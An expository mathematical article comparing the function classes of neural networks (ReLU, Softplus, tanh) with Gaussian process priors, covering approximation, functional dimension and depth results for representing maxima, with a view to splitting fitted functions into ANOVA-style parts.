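# The functions a neural network can represent, compared with a Gaussian process prior, and what this means for splitting a function into parts

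## Background: networks, Gaussian processes and sets of functions

Neural networks and Gaussian processes are both used for regression, which means estimating an unknown function from a finite number of noisy measurements. A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the formula fits the measurements well. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which the measurements then narrow down. The two methods have different sets of candidate functions.

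The difference becomes a problem when an analyst wants to split the fitted function into parts. A biologist may model a gene's expression in a cell as a function of how far the cell has progressed through an immune response and which stimulant triggered the response, and then ask how much of the variation comes from progress alone, from the stimulant alone, and from the two in combination. Two models can fit the same data about equally well and still give different answers. In *Neural Decomposition*, Märtens and Yau (2020) fitted the same split to 500 synthetic data points with a Gaussian process and with small neural networks. The parts from the two methods differed only slightly under constraints that make the split unique, but differed a great deal without them. They also remarked that the functions to which a Gaussian process gives positive probability need not overlap with the functions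 a network can compute. This remark does not establish how different the two sets are, or how much of a disagreement between parts is due to that difference.

### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed one-dimensional function $\sigma$, the activation function, to each coordinate of the result. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a network with $L$ hidden layers,

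$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\big) \ \text{ for } l = 1,\dots,L, \qquad f(x) = W^{(L+1)} h^{(L)} + b^{(L+1)}.$$

The coordinates of $h^{(l)}$ are the hidden units of layer $l$, and the number of units is the layer's width. The network's depth is $L$, which does not count the output layer. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) do count it in *Dive into Deep Learning*, so their network with one hidden layer has two layers. Depth, width and wiring make up the architecture, which the engineer chooses before training. Training changes only the weights and biases.

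With one hidden layer of $H$ units and a single output, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of bent or curved ramps:

$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{H} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

The network has $H(d+2)+1$ parameters. Märtens and Yau used $H = 64$ in their comparison, which gives 193 parameters for a function of one variable and 257 for a function of two. These networks are tiny by current standards, but not for 500 data points.

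Without the activation function the layers would add nothing. An affine function (a linear map plus a constant) of an affine function is again affine, so $W^{(2)}(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}) + b^{(2)}$ collapses to $Wx + b$ with $W = W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$ and $b = W^{(2)}b^{(1)} + b^{(2)}$. Three activation functions matter in what follows:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0,t), \qquad \mathrm{Softplus}(t) = \log(1+e^t), \qquad \tanh(t) = \frac{1-e^{-2t}}{1+e^{-2t}}.$$

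ReLU, the rectified linear unit, has a kink at zero and is straight on either side. Tanh is smooth and levels off at $-1$ and $1$. Softplus is a rounded ReLU that always lies above ReLU. The gap is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at $t = 0$ and shrinks on either side. The rounding can be made arbitrarily tight, since $\lambda^{-1}\log(1+e^{\lambda t})$ tends to $\max(0,t)$ as $\lambda$ grows (Zhang and colleagues set a general version of this as an exercise). In a Softplus network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $\lambda$ is enough to sharpen the corner this way.

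With ReLU as the activation $\sigma$, the two-hidden-unit network $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$ computes $|x|$ exactly. With Softplus and the same weights, it computes a smooth function that approaches $|x|$ far from zero but has a minimum of $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$ instead of 0. The function class of a network is the set of all functions it can compute as its weights and biases vary over all possible values. The architecture and activation determine this set before any data arrive.

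### Gaussian processes

The chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006) defines a Gaussian process as a family of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. In regression, these variables are the values $f(x)$ of an unknown function, one for each input $x$. A mean function $m(x)$ and a kernel $k(x,x')$ determine the process. The mean function is the expected value of $f(x)$, and most authors set it to zero. The kernel is the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$.

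The kernel decides what kind of function comes out. Suppose $f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. This is a Gaussian process with kernel $k(x,x') = 1 + xx'$, and every function drawn from it is a straight line. No amount of data will make it bend. The kernel that Märtens and Yau have in mind is far more flexible. It is the squared exponential,

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

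with a variance $\sigma_f^2$ for the vertical scale and a length-scale $\ell$, roughly the distance one has to move along $x$ before the function changes much. Two values one length-scale apart have correlation $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$, and at three length-scales the correlation is down to about 0.01. Functions drawn from this process are smooth curves. For several inputs, Märtens, Campbell and Yau (2018), in *Decomposing feature-level variation with Covariate Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, give each input its own length-scale.

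Now let data arrive: inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and measurements $y_i = f(x_i) + \text{noise}$, where the noise is independent and Gaussian with variance $s^2$. Conditioning the process on the measurements gives another Gaussian process, the posterior. With a zero prior mean, its mean is

$$\bar f(x) = k(x)^{\top} (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

where $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between the data inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each data input. Setting $\alpha = (K+s^2I)^{-1}y$ turns the formula into $\bar f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$, a weighted sum of kernel bumps, one centred on each data point.

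Two data points are few enough to do by hand. Take measurements $y_1 = 1$ at $x_1 = 0$ and $y_2 = 2$ at $x_2 = 1$, with $\sigma_f = \ell = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.1$. The kernel value between the two inputs is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$, so

$$K + s^2 I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.607 \\ 0.607 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det = 1.21 - 0.368 = 0.842.$$

Inverting the matrix gives $\alpha_1 = (1.1 \cdot 1 - 0.607 \cdot 2)/0.842 = -0.134$ and $\alpha_2 = (1.1 \cdot 2 - 0.607 \cdot 1)/0.842 = 1.892$. The posterior mean is therefore

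$$\bar f(x) = -0.134\, e^{-x^2/2} + 1.892\, e^{-(x-1)^2/2}.$$

The posterior mean equals 1.01 and 1.81 at the data points. It falls slightly short of the second measurement, which the noise term allows. Far from the data, it returns to zero, the prior mean.

It helps to set this curve beside two functions that a ReLU network can compute and that pass exactly through both points.

| $x$ | Gaussian process mean | $1+\max(0,x)$ | $1+\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$ |
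|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |

Between the data points the three nearly agree, but at $x = 3$ they differ widely. The Gaussian process also supplies a posterior variance, $k(x,x) - k(x)^\top (K+s^2I)^{-1}k(x)$, which shows how uncertain its prediction is. The corresponding standard deviation is 0.30 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.99 at $x = 3$, almost as large as under the prior. Comparing posterior means with network outputs, as Märtens and Yau did, leaves this information out.

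### Distances between functions

To say that two fitted functions are close, one needs a distance. Over a stated range of inputs, the $L^1$ and $L^2$ distances between $f$ and $g$ are

$$\|f-g\|_1 = \int |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx, \qquad \|f-g\|_2 = \left(\int (f(x)-g(x))^2\,dx\right)^{1/2}.$$

The $L^1$ distance, which Märtens and Yau used, is the area between the two curves. The $L^2$ distance gives extra weight to large gaps. If two functions on $[0,1]$ differ by 0.1 everywhere, both distances are 0.1. If they differ by 1 on a tenth of the interval and agree elsewhere, the $L^1$ distance is still 0.1 but the $L^2$ distance is 0.32.

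Neither distance measures smoothness. The $L^1$ distance over the whole line between ReLU and the sharpened Softplus $\lambda^{-1}\log(1+e^{\lambda t})$ is $\pi^2/(6\lambda^2)$, which is 1.64 for $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.016 for $\lambda = 10$. Yet ReLU has a corner, while the sharpened Softplus has derivatives of every order for every $\lambda$. A function can therefore lie outside a model's function class even when members of the class come arbitrarily close to it.

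The $L^2$ distance comes from an inner product, $\langle f,g\rangle = \int f(x)g(x)\,dx$, and two functions are orthogonal when it is zero. Orthogonality depends on the interval of integration. For example, $x$ and $x^2$ are orthogonal on $[-1,1]$ but not on $[0,1]$, where their inner product is $1/4$. Many authors weight these integrals by a probability density over the inputs, so that common inputs count for more. Orthogonality is useful for splitting a function into parts because, when $f$ and $g$ average to zero and are orthogonal, the cross term in $\int (f+g)^2$ vanishes and the variance of $f+g$ is the variance of $f$ plus the variance of $g$. We can then calculate what share of the variation each part accounts for.

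### Splitting a function into parts

The split that Märtens and Yau fitted has the form

$$f(z,c) = f_0 + f_z(z) + f_c(c) + f_{zc}(z,c),$$

a constant, a part that depends on $z$ alone, a part that depends on $c$ alone, and an interaction that depends on both. Statisticians call the single-input parts main effects and the whole scheme a functional ANOVA decomposition, after the analysis of variance. With more inputs there are more terms, up to one that involves every input. Each term is a component.

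For example, let $f(z,c) = 2 + z + 3c + zc$, with $z$ and $c$ independent and uniform on $[-1,1]$. The constant is 2, the main effects are $z$ and $3c$, and the interaction is $zc$. The main effects and the interaction are orthogonal and have variances $1/3$, 3 and $1/9$, so $c$ alone accounts for 87 per cent of the variance, $z$ alone for 10 per cent and the interaction for 3 per cent.

Analysts traditionally built the components from linear maps, smoothing splines or Gaussian processes. Märtens, Campbell and Yau used Gaussian processes. Märtens and Yau then used a separate neural network for each component, mainly because the Gaussian process version needs too much memory when the data have many output features, as gene expression data do. *Neural-ANOVA* (2024) starts with one network that has already learned the whole function, then obtains the components by integrating over subsets of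 the inputs.

### What can make two decompositions differ

A disagreement between two fitted decompositions can have three separate causes, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

A neural network and a Gaussian process may be able to produce different functions. A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of 64 units computes a chain of straight segments with at most 64 kinks, while the posterior mean under a squared exponential kernel is a sum of smooth bumps and has no kinks. The functions a network can produce make up its function class. For a Gaussian process, "can produce" could refer to the random functions drawn from the process (its sample paths), the functions those draws come arbitrarily close to (its support), or the functions that can occur as posterior means (which lie in a space called the RKHS). These three sets generally differ.

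The models may also tend towards different functions among the many that fit the data. Both ReLU functions in the table belong to the function class and pass through the two data points, so the choice between them depends on the starting weights, the training algorithm and any penalty on large weights. For a Gaussian process, the kernel determines the set of functions and most of the tendency towards particular functions within it. In the two-point example, raising the length-scale from 1 to 3 changes the prediction at $x = 3$ from 0.25 to 1.66 with the same data. Researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias. Its effect is largest where data are sparse, so two models that agree closely on the data can still have different biases.

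Finally, there may be more than one way to split the same function into parts. The example above also equals $-1 + (z+3)(c+1)$ at every input. This form has a constant, no main effects and an interaction that accounts for all of the variation. Neither more data nor a more flexible model would distinguish the two splits, because their predictions are identical everywhere. The parts become identifiable, meaning that the function determines them uniquely, only after the analyst adds a rule. The usual rule is a sum-to-zero constraint, which requires each component to average to zero over each of its own inputs. The term $(z+3)(c+1)$ averages to $z+3$ over $c$, so the rule excludes it, while $z$, $3c$ and $zc$ all satisfy the rule.

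## The functions a finite network can represent

The activation function settles what kind of function a network computes. Width and depth then settle how complicated that function can get.

### What the activation function decides

A ReLU hidden unit is either off, with output zero, or on, with an output that is affine in its inputs. Wherever no unit changes state, the network is a chain of affine maps and is therefore affine. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, meaning a continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit changes state along a straight line in the plane, so a network with 64 hidden units has at most $1 + 64 + \binom{64}{2} = 2081$ pieces. These pieces cannot all be chosen independently, since that would take three numbers per piece, or 6,243 in all, and the network has only 257 parameters.

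*The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces* (Lindsey, 2026) uses bends to describe the functions that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent. With two inputs, each bend must run along an entire line (with more inputs, an entire hyperplane), and the gradient jumps by the same amount all along it. Dereich and Kassing had already proved that a function with $q$ bends and one output needs $q$, $q+1$ or $q+2$ units. With one input, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has one bend and needs one unit, while $|x|$ has one bend and needs two. The function $x$ has no bends and needs two units, as in $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

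The function $\max(0, x_1, x_2)$ does not fit this pattern. It has a crease along the line $x_1 = x_2$, but only on the half where both inputs are positive. On the other half it is zero on both sides of the line. No network with one hidden layer computes it, however wide the layer is. *Exact Representation of Piecewise Polynomial Finite Element Functions by Two-Hidden-Layer Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses the same criterion to prove that some piecewise linear functions on a mesh need two hidden layers. In this example a second layer with a single unit is enough:

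$$\max(0,x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)\big).$$

Softplus and tanh networks compute smooth functions that are also analytic, so their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. The two ReLU functions tabulated earlier, $1+\max(0,x)$ and $1+\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$, agree up to $x=1$ and then separate. Two Softplus networks that agree exactly up to $x=1$ cannot separate afterwards.

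ReLU and Softplus networks therefore have almost no functions in common. An analytic function that is affine on some open set is affine everywhere, so affine functions are the only ones that both kinds of network can compute, at any width and depth. The remark by Märtens and Yau about sets that need not overlap also applies to two of their own networks. But a sharpened Softplus can be made as close to ReLU as one likes, so an empty overlap is weak evidence that two models will make different predictions.

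Squaring, $\sigma(t) = t^2$, is an example of an activation that cripples a network. One hidden layer of squaring units computes

$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{H} a_j (w_j \cdot x + b_j)^2,$$

and when the squares are multiplied out, only a quadratic polynomial is left. With two inputs, every such polynomial is a combination of $1, x_1, x_2, x_1^2, x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$, so the class has six dimensions at most. Three units already reach all six, because a quadratic in two variables corresponds to a symmetric $3\times 3$ matrix and three eigenvectors diagonalise it. The other 61 units of a 64-unit network add nothing. The class does contain the example $2 + z + 3c + zc$ exactly, since $zc = \tfrac14\big[(z+c)^2 - (z-c)^2\big]$. A ReLU network can only approximate it.

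### Approximating a function and representing it

Polynomials are the only continuous activations that fail in this way. Let $\sigma$ be continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function $g$ on a closed and bounded set $K$, and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there are a width $H$ and weights such that

$$\max_{x \in K}\Big|\,g(x) - b_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{H} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j)\Big| < \varepsilon.$$

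This is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko published a version for S-shaped activations in 1989, and Moshe Leshno and colleagues found the exact condition on $\sigma$ in 1993.

For ReLU and a single input the theorem amounts to joining dots. Divide $[0,1]$ into 64 equal intervals and connect the points of $x^2$ at their ends by straight segments. The resulting function is

$$\tfrac{1}{64}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{63} \tfrac{2}{64}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac{j}{64}\big),$$

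which takes 64 units. Its error is largest halfway along each segment, where it equals $1/(4\cdot 64^2) \approx 0.00006$. That is far below the noise in any ordinary data set.

The width in the theorem depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so no fixed network is guaranteed to be accurate enough for every $\varepsilon$. For example, no ReLU network represents $x^2$ exactly. The approximation is also guaranteed only on the bounded set $K$. At $x=3$, outside $K$, the network above has the value 4.97, while $x^2$ is 9. The theorem gives no method for finding the weights.

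### The shape of the class

Some authors call a network's function class its functional subspace. The name misleads, because a linear subspace contains the sum and the average of any two of its members. Take two ReLU networks with one hidden unit each, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. Their average,

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

has kinks at 0 and at 1, and a one-unit network has at most one kink. The average therefore needs a second unit. In the same way, the average of two 64-unit networks can need 128 units.

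A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, proved that the function class of a fixed architecture is never convex, except possibly when the activation is a polynomial. For ReLU, the sigmoid and some other activations, even the set of all functions within distance $r$ of the class is not convex, however large $r$ is, where the distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values.

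As a result, a best fit need not be unique. For example, consider the one-unit ReLU networks closest to $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$ in $L^2$ distance. Some ramp fits better than every constant, so a best fit cannot be constant. Its mirror image is therefore a different function that fits equally well, and at least two functions tie for best. Their average fits better than either, but it has two kinks, so a one-unit network cannot represent it.

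The class can also lack its own edges. Consider the tanh network with two hidden units

$$f_n(x) = n\big(\tanh(x + \tfrac1n) - \tanh(x)\big).$$

As $n$ grows, this difference quotient tends to the derivative of tanh, $1-\tanh^2(x)$, which is a smooth bump. The two differ by at most $0.385/n$ at every $x$, which is below 0.004 when $n = 100$. But no finite tanh network with one hidden layer computes the bump exactly, because as functions of a complex variable, sums of tanh units have only simple poles and the bump has double poles. The class of functions these networks can represent is therefore not closed, meaning that a sequence of functions in the class can converge to a function outside it.

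In the example, the two output weights, $n$ and $-n$, grow without limit as the fit improves. Petersen and colleagues proved that if a target function has no best approximation in the class, the weights of any sequence of networks that approaches the smallest possible error must grow without limit. Capping the size of the weights makes the class closed.

ReLU behaves somewhat better. The class is still not closed in $L^1$ or $L^2$ distance, since $n\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac1n)\big)$ comes within an $L^1$ distance of $1/(2n)$ of a step from 0 to 1, and no ReLU network has a jump. If distance means the largest gap on a bounded region, however, ReLU networks with one hidden layer do form a closed class. Petersen and colleagues proved this and conjectured that the same holds for deeper ReLU networks. In October 2026 Lindsey disproved the conjecture with a network that has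 two inputs and hidden layers of three and two units. Let $u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, $u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, and set

$$g_0 = u_1 + u_2 - u_3,\qquad h_1 = -4u_1 + u_2 + 2u_3,\qquad h_2 = -2u_1 + 4u_2,$$
$$f_M = \mathrm{ReLU}(M g_0 + h_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(M g_0 + h_2).$$

The function $g_0$ is zero where the inputs have the same sign and positive where their signs differ. Where it is positive and $M$ is large, both units are on, the terms $Mg_0$ cancel, and $h_1 - h_2$ remains. Where it is zero, $M$ has no effect and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ remains. The limit joins these two formulas into one piecewise linear function, and Lindsey proved that no weights in the same architecture produce it. Claude Opus 5.5 found the sequence in a search that she directed. As in the tanh example, two hidden units become almost identical, and growing weights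 magnify their small difference. Lindsey also proved that any continuous limit of functions from one fixed ReLU architecture is still piecewise linear, so a ReLU network must grow to converge to a smooth curve.

The distance between two networks' weights is also a poor measure of how far apart their functions are. Three ReLU units can make a narrow bump of height 0.0001 whose sides have slope 10,000. The bump is within 0.0001 of the zero function everywhere, but at least one weight must be larger than 57 in size, because three units with no weight above $W$ in size can produce a slope of at most $3W^2$. Petersen and colleagues proved that functions can be this close while their weights are far apart for every Lipschitz activation that is not constant, which includes all the common ones. A training run may therefore reach a small error while its weights are still far from the best ones, and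 its steps are then small because the error is small. Comparisons between networks, or between a network and a Gaussian process, have to be made on the functions.

### Counting independent directions

A network's parameter count overstates the size of its function class. A more accurate count comes from small changes. Choose some weights $\theta$ and a finite list $X$ of inputs, nudge each parameter in turn, and record how the outputs at those inputs respond. The responses form a matrix of derivatives, and its rank is the number of independent ways in which the outputs can move. The functional dimension is the largest rank that any weights and any inputs give:

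$$\max_{\theta,\,X}\ \operatorname{rank}\left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(X)}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit always has one direction in which the weights can change without changing the function. Rescaling by $\lambda > 0$, which sharpens the corner of a Softplus unit, has no effect here because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda t) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. Reordering the units of a layer also leaves the function unchanged, but it jumps from one set of weights to another, so it doesn't reduce the dimension of the set of functions.

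The functional dimension is therefore at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that it equals this number for every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. Earlier proofs needed extra conditions, such as layers that never get wider from input to output.

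A network with 2 inputs, 64 hidden units and 1 output has 257 parameters, so its functional dimension is $257 - 64 = 193$. A direct count gives the same number. Each unit bends the function along a line in the plane, where two numbers specify the line and one specifies the size of the bend. Adding the output bias gives $3 \cdot 64 + 1 = 193$. The theorem does not cover networks with a single input, but in that case each unit contributes two numbers, the position and size of one kink, so the total is $2 \cdot 64 + 1 = 129$.

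Märtens and Yau made their comparison with 500 data points. If each main effect and the interaction has its own ReLU network of this size, the three networks together have $193 + 193 + 257 = 643$ parameters but only $129 + 129 + 193 - 2 = 449$ independent directions. The 2 is subtracted because the three output constants all shift the sum in the same way. With fewer than 500 independent directions, an exact fit is impossible for almost every set of 500 noisy measurements. Softplus networks lose no directions to rescaling, so the same count gives 641. The choice of activation alone therefore changes the model's capacity by almost 200 dimensions. These counts are upper limits, because units that stay off over the whole data range contribute nothing and training need not use every available direction.

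Rescaling and reordering are not always the only ways to get one function from different weights. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this example with three hidden units:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1) - 6$$
$$=\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2+2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1) - 10.$$

Every unit on the second line points the opposite way. Reversing a unit changes the function by an affine term, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$, and here the three affine terms add up to a constant. Both sides equal $-6$ at the origin. Ramakrishnan proved that, with one hidden layer, every symmetry beyond the obvious ones comes from this identity, and that the weights without any hidden symmetry are dense.

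Grillo and Montúfar call weights identifiable when the function determines them up to rescaling and reordering. They prove that every architecture their theorem covers has an open region of weight space where all weights are identifiable, but weights elsewhere may not be. They also constructed an open region where the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no smaller sub-network computes it. These results are about weights, and whether a function determines its main effects and interactions is a separate question.

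### How many layers exact representation needs

Every ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and a large enough ReLU network can represent any piecewise linear function. For many years nobody knew how deep such a network has to be.

Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every piecewise linear function of $n$ inputs is a finite sum of terms $\pm\max(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_{n+1})$, where each $\ell_i$ is affine. A network can compute these terms in parallel and add them in its output layer. One hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers, since $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Repeating this in pairs gives the maximum of four numbers in two layers and of eight in three. Arora and colleagues concluded in 2018 that $\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$ hidden layers are enough to represent any piecewise linear function of $n$ inputs.

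In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that the tournament is optimal. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the conjecture for networks with integer weights, and other groups proved it or weaker versions under other restrictions. But for unrestricted weights, nobody could show that any function needs more than two hidden layers.

Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, refuted the conjecture. They wrote the maximum of five numbers $a, b, c, d, e$, for which the tournament needs three layers, as half of a signed sum of nine terms:

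$$\max(a,b,c,d,e) = \tfrac12\Big(Q + \sum_{u\in\{a,b,c,d\}} P_u \;-\! \sum_{u\in\{a,b\},\ v\in\{c,d\}} R_{uv}\Big).$$

The terms are

$$Q = \max(2e,\ a+b,\ c+d),\qquad R_{uv} = \max(Q,\ u+v),$$
$$P_a = \max\big(2e,\ a+b,\ \max(a,c)+\max(a,d)\big),$$

and $P_b$, $P_c$ and $P_d$ follow by exchanging letters. Each term takes two hidden layers. For $P_a$, the first layer finds the pairwise maxima $\max(2e, a+b)$, $\max(a,c)$ and $\max(a,d)$, and the second compares the first of these with the sum of the other two. To check the formula, suppose $a$ is the largest input. Then $P_a = 2a$, while $P_b = R_{bc}$, $P_c = R_{ac}$, $P_d = R_{ad}$ and $Q = R_{bd}$. Everything cancels except $\tfrac12 \cdot 2a$. If $e$ is the largest, all nine terms equal $2e$ and the result is $e$. The remaining cases follow by symmetry.

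Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, considered a large family of two-layer building blocks, each the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima, and averaged every block over all orderings of the inputs. Since the maximum does not depend on input order either, they only had to check inputs sorted from smallest to largest, where the maximum is the last one. This reduced the search to a finite system of linear equations with rational coefficients, which they solved exactly by computer. The solutions gave two-layer networks that compute the maximum of up to 12 numbers. They then reused these networks inside deeper ones.

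| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 numbers | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Rueß and colleagues conjectured that ReLU networks with two hidden layers can exactly represent every piecewise linear function of any number of inputs, but thought that a proof would need new ideas. In August 2026, *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) described the question as still open, with two layers as the best general lower bound. In October, *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved the conjecture.

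The argument represents functions as polytopes (polygons, polyhedra and their higher-dimensional analogues). Each polytope $P$ has a function $h_P(x) = \max_{p\in P} \langle p, x\rangle$, where $\langle p,x\rangle$ is the dot product. The maximum of $n$ numbers is the function of the simplex whose corners are the $n$ unit vectors, which is a triangle for $n=3$ and a tetrahedron for $n=4$. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one polytope to every point of the other. Taking the larger of two functions corresponds to taking the convex hull of both polytopes together. One hidden layer can build line segments and add them to make boxes with slanted sides. A second hidden layer can make a pyramid by taking the convex hull of such a box and a single point. The problem is then to build a simplex by adding and subtracting these pyramids.

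Cutting a shape into pieces requires no extra layers, because if a cut divides $P$ into $A$ and $B$, then $h_P = h_A + h_B - h_{A\cap B}$. For example, if we cut the segment $[0,2]$ at 1, the two halves and the cut point give $\max(0,x) + \max(x,2x) - x$, which equals $\max(0,2x)$, the function of the whole segment. The cut faces have lower dimension, so they correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which induction on $n$ covers.

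Brunck and colleagues first enlarge the simplex $n$ times, shift it to centre it at the origin, and cut it according to the signs of the coordinates. When $n=3$, this cuts a triangle of side 3 into three triangles of side 1 and three parallelograms. In general, $n$ of the pieces are copies of the original simplex, and every other piece is a sum of lower-dimensional simplices, which the induction already covers. They then construct a family of pyramids, some counted positively and some negatively, whose overlaps reproduce these pieces with known multiplicities. For $n=3$ the pyramids are twelve triangles, and their signed overlaps add up to $+1$ on each parallelogram and $-2$ on each small triangle. Apart from terms that involve only two numbers at a time, the parallelograms contribute nothing and the three small triangles contribute $-6$ times the function of the original triangle, so dividing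 by $-6$ gives the maximum of three numbers. For general $n$ the divisor is $n!$ up to sign.

They also gave a second, more abstract proof. Claude Code translated the combinatorial argument into the proof checker Lean.

The older lower bounds remain true because they apply to networks with restricted weights, while the construction depends on dividing by large numbers. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert had shown how the required depth grows when the denominators of the weights lack some prime factor, which implies that a two-layer network for the maximum of $n$ numbers must divide by every prime up to roughly $\sqrt n$. With integer weights, the tournament is still the best possible.

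When we split a function into parts, the theorem changes little for the low-order components. One hidden layer represents every piecewise linear main effect exactly, and the tournament construction already showed that two are enough for interactions of two or three inputs. The theorem matters for components of four or more inputs, and for networks that learn the whole function at once.

### What two layers cost and what depth still buys

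The proof uses $n!\,2^{n-2}$ pyramids, not counting the lower-dimensional corrections. That is 960 for five numbers and about 929 million for ten. For five numbers, the formula of Bakaev and colleagues has nine terms. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) replaces the recursion with a single direct construction, which computes the maximum of $N$ numbers with $\binom N2 + N + 1$ units in the first hidden layer and $2^{O(N\log N)}$ in the second, compared with $2^{\Theta(N^2)}$ for the recursive method. The first width cannot shrink by much, since known lower bounds also grow like $N^2/2$. For the second, Zimmermann found no lower bound that grows with $N$, so nobody knows whether the layer needs to be this wide.

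Small cases suggest that a network with two hidden layers may not need to be as large as Zimmermann's general formula makes it. For the maximum of six numbers, the formula gives widths of 22 and 315,872, while *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives an explicit network with widths 17 and 41. A tournament is still smaller, with three hidden layers of 9, 5 and 3 units, or 17 units in total against 58. Its size grows only in proportion to $N$.

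An arbitrary function needs a still larger network, because it must compute a separate maximum for every term in Wang and Sun's sum. The best known bound on the number of terms, from Bakaev and colleagues, is a constant times $p^{n+1}$, where $p$ is the number of distinct affine pieces.

Depth can save far more than this. On $[0,1]$ the tent function $T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each further application of $T$ doubles the number of teeth. Ten applications give a sawtooth of 1,024 straight segments, which a network with ten hidden layers of two units each computes with 61 parameters. With one hidden layer, every kink needs its own unit, so the same sawtooth takes at least 1,023 units and 3,070 parameters.

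Grillo and Montúfar proved that, for most architectures, there is an open region of weights whose functions no shallower network with generic weights can compute, however wide it is. They call weights generic when they avoid a finite list of exact coincidences, such as three first-layer lines meeting at one point of the plane, or a product of weight matrices losing rank. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are generic with probability one.

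This is consistent with the two-layer theorem. A two-layer network can represent such a function, but only if its weights satisfy exact relations. The signed pyramids suggest why, since thousands of creases have to cancel and do so only when the coefficients are exactly right. Gradient training starts from random weights, and there is no evident reason it would end at weights that satisfy these relations. With slightly wrong weights, the shallow network would still be close to the target on any bounded region, but faint creases would remain where the exact construction has none.

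## The functions a Gaussian process prior covers

A network's architecture and activation fix one function class, but a Gaussian process has no single corresponding class. A typical Gaussian process gives every individual function probability zero, so the remark by Märtens and Yau about functions with positive probability, taken literally, applies to no function. To see why, take any function $g$ and an input $x$ with $k(x,x) > 0$. For the random function $F$ to equal $g$ everywhere, $F(x)$ must equal $g(x)$. But $F(x)$ is a Gaussian random variable with positive variance, so it has probability zero of equaling any value fixed in advance.

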